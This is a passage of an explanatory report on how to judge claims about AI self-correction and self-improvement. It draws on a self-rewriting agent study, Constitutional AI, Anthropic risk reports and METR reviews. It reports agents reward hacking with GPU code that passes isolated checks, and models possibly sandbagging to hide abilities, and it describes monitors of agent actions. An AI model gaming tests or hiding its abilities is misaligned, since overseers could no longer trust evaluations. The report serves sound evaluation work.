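| Engineers' agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

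The final agent beat the first by more than three standard errors on each of the first three benchmarks. It also did better on the weather test, but that result comes from three runs of a single task. These results are good evidence for the first of the five claims, that the final system is better. The evidence that the final agent beats the engineers' agent is weaker. It was clearly ahead on ALE-Bench, but its lead was about one standard error on MLE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench.

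The evidence that gains accumulated is weaker. Between steps 47 and 85, the agent improved on ALE-Bench but hardly changed on the other three benchmarks. It is also unclear whether the gains would repeat, because the outside scores all come from agents found in a single run, the one that accepted seven rewrites. The standard errors on these scores show how much one agent's results vary, not how much the final agent would vary if someone ran the eight-day search again.

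Differences in the code may explain why the final agent did better. The first agent copied its whole history into each prompt, while the final agent used a short summary. This made prompts about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench, which left more of the budget for trying solutions. The final agent also alternated between several strategies, whereas the first kept refining its best solution. Other retained changes had no effect. For example, one new rule was meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it over the outside tests, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

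Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, defined as writing graphics-processor code that was fast in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up when used to train a model. The rate fell from 55% of 38 cases with the first agent to 32% with the final one. The engineers' agent did it in 39%, only about three more cases than the final agent. The loop did not choose agents by their reward-hacking rate, so the fall is not explained by choosing an agent that got a lucky grade.

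#### Does the new agent improve agents better?

The engineers' agent did all the rewriting in the main run. Each accepted rewrite became the next version to be edited but never did any editing itself, so the run could not show that the rewritten agents were better at improving agents.

Srikanth and colleagues tested that claim separately, in what they call an ignition test. They started two sets of three 50-step runs from the step-47 agent. The step-47 agent did the rewriting in the first set, and the engineers' agent did it in the second. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively.

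The design is a proper swap test because both sets of runs use the same starting system and the same number of steps. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but the researchers consider three runs per set too few to establish that it improves agents faster, and they do not claim that either is the better improver. Both averages also come from the tasks that guided the search. Luck should inflate the two sets about equally, but a difference on those tasks might not carry over to others. A conclusive test would need more runs and would have to test each run's final agent on the outside benchmarks, which Srikanth and colleagues judged too expensive.

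## Setting standards for claims that bear on safety

Srikanth and colleagues could leave it open whether their rewritten agent had become a better improver, because no urgent decision depended on the answer. A company that is about to release a model has to decide on the evidence it has. Three kinds of claim about self-correction and self-improvement enter into such decisions:

- A model repairs its own harmful or false outputs, so people can supervise it less.
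- AI is speeding up its own development, so people have less time to prepare for stronger systems.
- A system cannot yet improve itself dangerously, so stricter safeguards can wait.

The checks in the earlier sections mostly guard against overstating an improvement, which is what the first claim needs. For the third claim, the greater risk is that an experiment will understate what the system can do.

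### Lower estimates and upper estimates

Suppose that taking precautions means a loss of 1 unit and prevents the harm, while a real danger without precautions means a loss of 20. If the chance of danger is *p*, the average loss without precautions is 20*p*, so precautions are worthwhile whenever *p* is above 5%. A warning can therefore justify precautions by showing that danger is somewhat likely, while a reassurance can justify skipping them only by showing that the chance is below 5%. People will disagree about the figure of 20, but reassurance needs more evidence than warning as long as a missed danger does much more harm than a needless precaution.

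A claim that a model repairs its outputs should therefore rest on a low estimate of the repair rate, measured under the conditions in which people will use the model. A claim that a system cannot improve itself should rest on a high estimate of its ability. This reverses the role of several experimental choices:

| Feature of the experiment | Claim that a model repairs its outputs | Claim that a system cannot improve itself |
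|---|---|---|
| Correct answers or exact scores guide the revision | Inflates the claim, unless users will have the same signal | Strengthens the claim if the system still fails |
| Testers tune the prompts | Inflates the claim, unless users get the same prompts | Necessary |
| The system makes many attempts and keeps the best | Inflates the claim, unless the deployed system works that way | Necessary, up to the budget a real system could have |
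| The first prompt is poor | Inflates the claim | Also inflates the claim, by hiding ability |

Olmo-3-7B's score on competition mathematics rose from 42% to 78% when its responses began with "Okay", so testers who used only the plain prompt would have missed nearly half of what the model could do. Oracle labels spoil a test of self-correction, but they are useful for testing whether a system can improve at all. If it fails to improve even with the correct answers to guide it, weaker feedback is unlikely to help it more.

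When a system gets feedback based on the correct answers, success is harder to interpret than failure, because no real system has the answers to open research problems. Testers can start with the strongest feedback and stop if the system fails. If it succeeds, they can gradually reduce the help to what a real system could obtain.

A system that fails every attempt in a short test may still succeed in a longer run. If a system fails all 300 attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. A system that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 300 about 74% of the time. Given 5,000 attempts and a program that recognises success, the same system would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. The 1% limit also applies only to the prompt, tools and budget used in the test.

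### Claims that a model repairs its own harmful outputs

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did the best-known early work on this. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues took a model whose training had aimed only at helpfulness and gave it prompts that people and models had written to draw out harmful replies:

1. The model replied, for example by explaining how to get into a neighbour's wifi.
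2. A second prompt asked it to criticise the reply according to a principle drawn at random from a short list.
3. A third prompt asked it to rewrite the reply and remove the harm.
4. After several rounds, the researchers trained a model on the revised replies.

Scoring models trained on human judgements rated the replies as less harmful after each round of revision, but also as less helpful. Large models did about as well when asked to revise without first criticising the reply, so the benefit did not depend on their explaining what was wrong.

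Kamoi and colleagues object that the first prompt in this study and a later one did not ask for harmless replies. They consider detecting harmful text a reasonable research topic, but say these experiments do not start from the best first answer the model could give. The objection is right about self-correction. It matters less for Bai and colleagues' aim of producing training examples, because harmful first drafts were useful for that. Their study supports using criticism and revision to train a safer model. It is weak evidence that a deployed model, already trained and instructed to avoid harm, will catch the harmful replies it still gives.

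*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), by Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, tested whether models give less biased answers when asked to, rather than whether they can correct answers they have already given. The tests covered social stereotypes, gendered pronouns for occupations, and race in law-school admissions. The researchers added a sentence to the question asking the model to avoid bias, and in one version the model also reasoned about how to do so before answering. Bias fell in models with at least about 22 billion parameters, and the effect generally grew with model size.

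That study tested a better first prompt, not self-correction in the sense used here, because no model revised an answer. Its success supports Kamoi and colleagues' objection. The study also found overcorrection in the admissions test, where the largest model slightly disfavoured Black applicants without the instruction but favoured them when it had the instruction and reasoned first. If the test had measured only bias against Black applicants, this result would have counted as a complete repair.

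A claim that revision makes a current model safer should be tested with a first prompt that already asks for safe and accurate answers, and it should use a cautious estimate of the benefit. Suppose a company collects 300 harmful drafts that a model wrote under such a prompt, and revision removes the harm from 285, or 95%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 97%, so the company should plan for 8% of harmful drafts to get through. If the drafts came from single questions but users hold long conversations, even 92% may overestimate how often revision works. The company also has to count harmless answers that revision made harmful, evasive or false.

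Conditions of use include periods when a safeguard is not working. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) for eleven months. A repair rate measured with every safeguard running would not have applied during those months.

Counts of what a safeguard caught are also hard to interpret. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), one of Anthropic's monitoring systems blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026. A second system flags about 100,000 records of finished work each week and passes the 50 or so most serious to people. A blocking rate could be low because the agents behave well or because the monitor misses most harmful actions. Testers could distinguish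 between these explanations by planting known violations and counting how many the monitor stops.

### Claims that AI is speeding up AI development

The monitoring figures come from a September 2026 post, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies publish three measurements: how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. For the first, Anthropic reported that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家 describes the method:

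1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the most specific level.
3. Claude investigated how the work in these categories was done and how much of it involved AI.
4. A separate Claude model rated each on a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

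On this scale, which the research group Epoch AI devised, AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. The raters found that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but that none of the work was fully autonomous.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks ways of checking an AI system from strongest to weakest, starting with formal verifiers and ending with the system's assessment of itself. Having one Claude model rate another's work is close to the weak end. However, the raters labelled only about 1% of tasks as led by AI in February, so they could not have wrongly given that label to more than about 1% of tasks that month. If the method was the same in both months, a constant tendency to exaggerate therefore cannot explain the rise to 26%.

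The raters' errors could still have changed over time. By summer, Claude may have written more of the records, and those records may have overstated its role. The figure could also be too low. If the raters recognise only 70% of the tasks that Claude leads and make no errors in the other direction, the true share is 37%. People could test both by rating a few hundred tasks from each month without seeing the dates or Claude's ratings.

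Even an exact share would not show how much faster the research goes. If the tasks Claude leads had taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the same work would finish 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with most other tasks, which could make the total speed-up larger, and some work, such as waiting for a training run, may take as long as before.

Anthropic has also tested whether its models choose good next steps in research. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, models were shown work sessions up to the point just before a researcher took a wrong turn. Mythos Preview picked a better step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for an earlier model, Opus 4.5. The test is useful for comparing models, but it includes only sessions in which the researcher went wrong, which is like testing revision only on wrong first answers.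 Suppose researchers go wrong in 20% of sessions, and the model would improve 64% of those steps but replace 25% of the good ones with worse ones. Following the model would then improve the next step in 12.8% of all sessions and worsen it in 20%. A complete test would also include sessions in which the researcher chose well.

Counts of code have a different weakness. Using them to measure productivity assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when a model writes it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but under this assumption, each of the economic models that Kwa (2026) applied implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive. Kwa works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, and presents the conclusion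 as a personal opinion that others there dispute.

Staff impressions are less reliable still. In a survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimates were that AI tools increased the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2 times and their speed by 3 times. They thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Yet *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes a METR trial from that year in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI while believing that it made them faster. The trial involved a different group and different measures, so it does not refute the survey, but it shows that people can be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

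A repeat of the trial would have been the best evidence available. METR tried to run one, but Bowley reports that METR could not get reliable results because developers had become unwilling to work without AI, even in a control group.

### Claims that a system cannot yet improve itself dangerously

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities requiring stronger safeguards, and several include a threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its highest self-improvement threshold at fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind has thresholds for automating and for accelerating machine-learning research, and its model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to FutureSearch (2026).

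"Not reached" is a claim that the model cannot reach the threshold, so its value depends on how hard the testers tried to reach it and how far short the model fell. The result also applies only to the date of the test. If the next test is six months away, the upper estimate has to allow for six more months of progress.

ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" in August 2026, but with less conviction, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Near-perfect scores show a model's minimum ability but not its maximum, so a saturated test can't support a claim that a model lacks an ability. The company then has to find a harder test or rely on less direct evidence.

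The threshold itself can be in the wrong place. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the case Anthropic had made in its February risk report. It pointed out that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. It also noted that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among its changes. An update can be an improvement, but a company that moves a threshold should also report the result against the old one, so that readers can tell whether a "not reached" result is due to the model or to the new threshold.

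Claims about a model's inability can support other safety claims too. In the same report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of unintended goals, was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the company was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's methods could confidently rule out misalignment or would necessarily detect a higher risk. If the reassurance rests on what the models can't do, it weakens as models become more capable.

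Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed its argument and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing.

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's August report assesses this risk, and its stated limitations include the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Better prompts may not reveal an ability that a model is withholding. Testers can train a copy of the model on the task, because training that rewards success makes withholding harder, but they can't be certain that this removes the problem. The report also includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. The review may catch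 faulty reasoning, but it isn't an independent check, because Claude is one of the systems whose honesty is in question.

### Combining two sets of requirements

The survey by Kamoi and colleagues ends with a checklist for studies of self-correction. It requires every study to:

- state which of the three research questions it addresses and which kind of set-up it uses
- keep correct answers and other oracle information out of the loop
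- report the amount of annotation and computation behind any extra training

It also recommends evaluating both the final answers and the feedback itself, for example by measuring how often the model detects an error. A study of whether a model can improve its own best answers must use a strong first prompt. If the study tests whether the model can do so alone, it must not add outside information during revision. Studies that claim to beat other methods need strong baselines, such as self-consistency.

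The checklist covers revision of a single answer. For systems that keep their changes, Chen, Zhu and Zheng turn their five claims and tests into a reporting standard. A paper needs to meet only the requirements for the claims it makes, but it should also state the tasks and conditions each claim covers and include a comparison at a matched budget.

Such a standard needs strict definitions. Only 60% of the 90 studies tested on tasks that had not been used for any selection, but 90% pass under a looser definition that accepts partial or unexplained separation. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also sort studies into five levels of evidence. The lowest is a demonstration without measurements, and the highest adds a comparison of improvers at a matched budget. The top level is only a summary, because a swap test is just one of several kinds of comparison it accepts.

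Neither set of requirements was written for safety decisions. Both cover claims of success, so they lack the upper estimate needed for a claim of inability, and neither specifies who should check the claims. They also let researchers choose what to measure. Gao and colleagues, for example, call their limit on harmful updates a safety criterion. With their acceptance rule, the largest drop from an earlier high score averaged 0.05 points instead of 4.96, but the scores measure only question answering and programming. The rule would accept an update that raised the score but also made the agent more willing to delete a user's files.

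The following table combines the two sets and adds what they lack.

| Claim | Required control | Disqualifying flaw | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model repairs its own harmful or false outputs | A first prompt that already asks for safe, accurate answers; the same revision message for every answer; a plain retry at equal cost | The request for safety appears only at the revision step, or a correct verdict decides which answers to revise | People or programs outside the development team, unaware of which draft is the revision |
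| A model and an outside checker repair them together | Fresh attempts with the same checker; planted errors to measure what it misses | The only figure is the number of errors caught | Testers whose planted errors the developer has not seen |
| A self-rewriting system has become better | Unused tasks, an independent grader and at least two full reruns | The only gain is in the score that guided the loop | A team that keeps the audit tasks from the developer |
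| Its improver has become better | A swap test at a matched budget | Rising scores are the only evidence | The same team, with saved copies of both improvers |
| AI is speeding up its developer's research | Comparable work without AI, or a stated earlier trend; human ratings of a sample; an estimate of other causes | Code counts, staff impressions or a model's own ratings are the only evidence | Evaluators with access to the raw records |
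| A system cannot yet improve itself dangerously | Tuned prompts, strong feedback, ample compute, training on the task, and an upper estimate below the threshold | A saturated test, a small budget, or a central estimate presented as a limit | Outside testers who run the model themselves and can publish an unfavourable result |

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", a claim that falls under the last two rows of the table. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) gives the baseline as the speed of the work without AI. Showing a speedup requires a lower estimate above 1, and showing that it is less than twofold requires an upper estimate below 2.

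The company expressed less certainty in the confidential version of its report than in the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that the confidential version's central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the report's figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement presented a central estimate as a limit, which is a disqualifying flaw by the standard in the table.

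METR then made its own estimate, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. If AI caused 80% of the extra pace, its own contribution was:

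| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate | Part due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.40 |
| Central | 1.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72 |
| Upper end of the interval | 2.8 | 1 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 2.44 |

The lower end of the range supports the claim that AI speeds up the research, though one alternative analysis shows very little acceleration. The claim that the speedup is "not yet by a factor of 2" is not supported at the upper end. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, may also understate the effect, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI then, while the company's claim is about the speedup relative to research without any AI.

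Several things weaken the comparison. METR's estimate describes October, and the August report describes models from July, so the company's statement could have been true when it was written. As Brinsa notes, the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the growth rate was only 1.4 times the earlier one when METR included models from all developers. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier measured progress had been unusually slow, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The index also covers only tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, which short summaries leave out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, says only that the company is developing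 its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But such a threshold is useful only if the company treats it as crossed when the upper estimate crosses it, and an indicator at 1.97 leaves almost no margin below a limit of 2.

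The claim is stronger on outside review. METR's staff worked with internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 people. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, so they could not test whether better prompts or larger budgets would have revealed more ability. Most of the team agreed on the estimate of about 2.

### What the standards cost

Reruns are the largest direct expense. The main AIDE² run took eight days, and its developers could not afford to check the results of their swap test on outside benchmarks. If every claim required three full reruns, many academic groups could not make any. The number of runs required could instead depend on how the claim will be used. One run is enough to report that a loop produced a dangerous ability, because it shows that this can happen. A company that says its loop does not produce such an ability needs many runs, since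 a loop that occasionally succeeds could still fail a few times in a row. Several short runs from saved points would cost less than repeating the whole search, though they would not show how much the result depended on luck before those points.

Confidentiality is harder to work around. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, and Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the removals made the work harder to check. The reason is plausible and also concerns safety, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could spread the effect the assessment was meant to warn about. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe and told readers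 that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

That relies heavily on one evaluator. METR said that it took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. It disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from the company after discussing a role there, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside.

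These objections bear more on whether METR could stop Anthropic from doing something than on whether its findings are right. In this case, METR published conclusions less comfortable than the company's own. A second evaluator could examine the same confidential evidence without knowing METR's conclusions, and publish only its estimate and range. Readers would still not see the evidence, but they would know whether two groups had interpreted it the same way.

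Careful checking also takes time, and AI models keep changing in the meantime. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed. If progress was twice as fast as before, models improved as much in those 16 weeks as they once did in 32. Waiting for all the controls would have made the finding more reliable but less useful. Warnings should therefore go out early, with their full range and a list of the missing controls, while reassurances should wait for the evidence. Early warnings also carry risks, because people may stop listening after several false ones, and a company may gain from exaggerating how powerful its models are.

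Some evidence cannot be collected later. METR lost its control group when developers would no longer work without AI, and even with a larger budget it could not now measure how fast they worked without it in 2025. Companies can avoid similar losses by saving models, prompts, task records and samples of unassisted work before they need them for a comparison.
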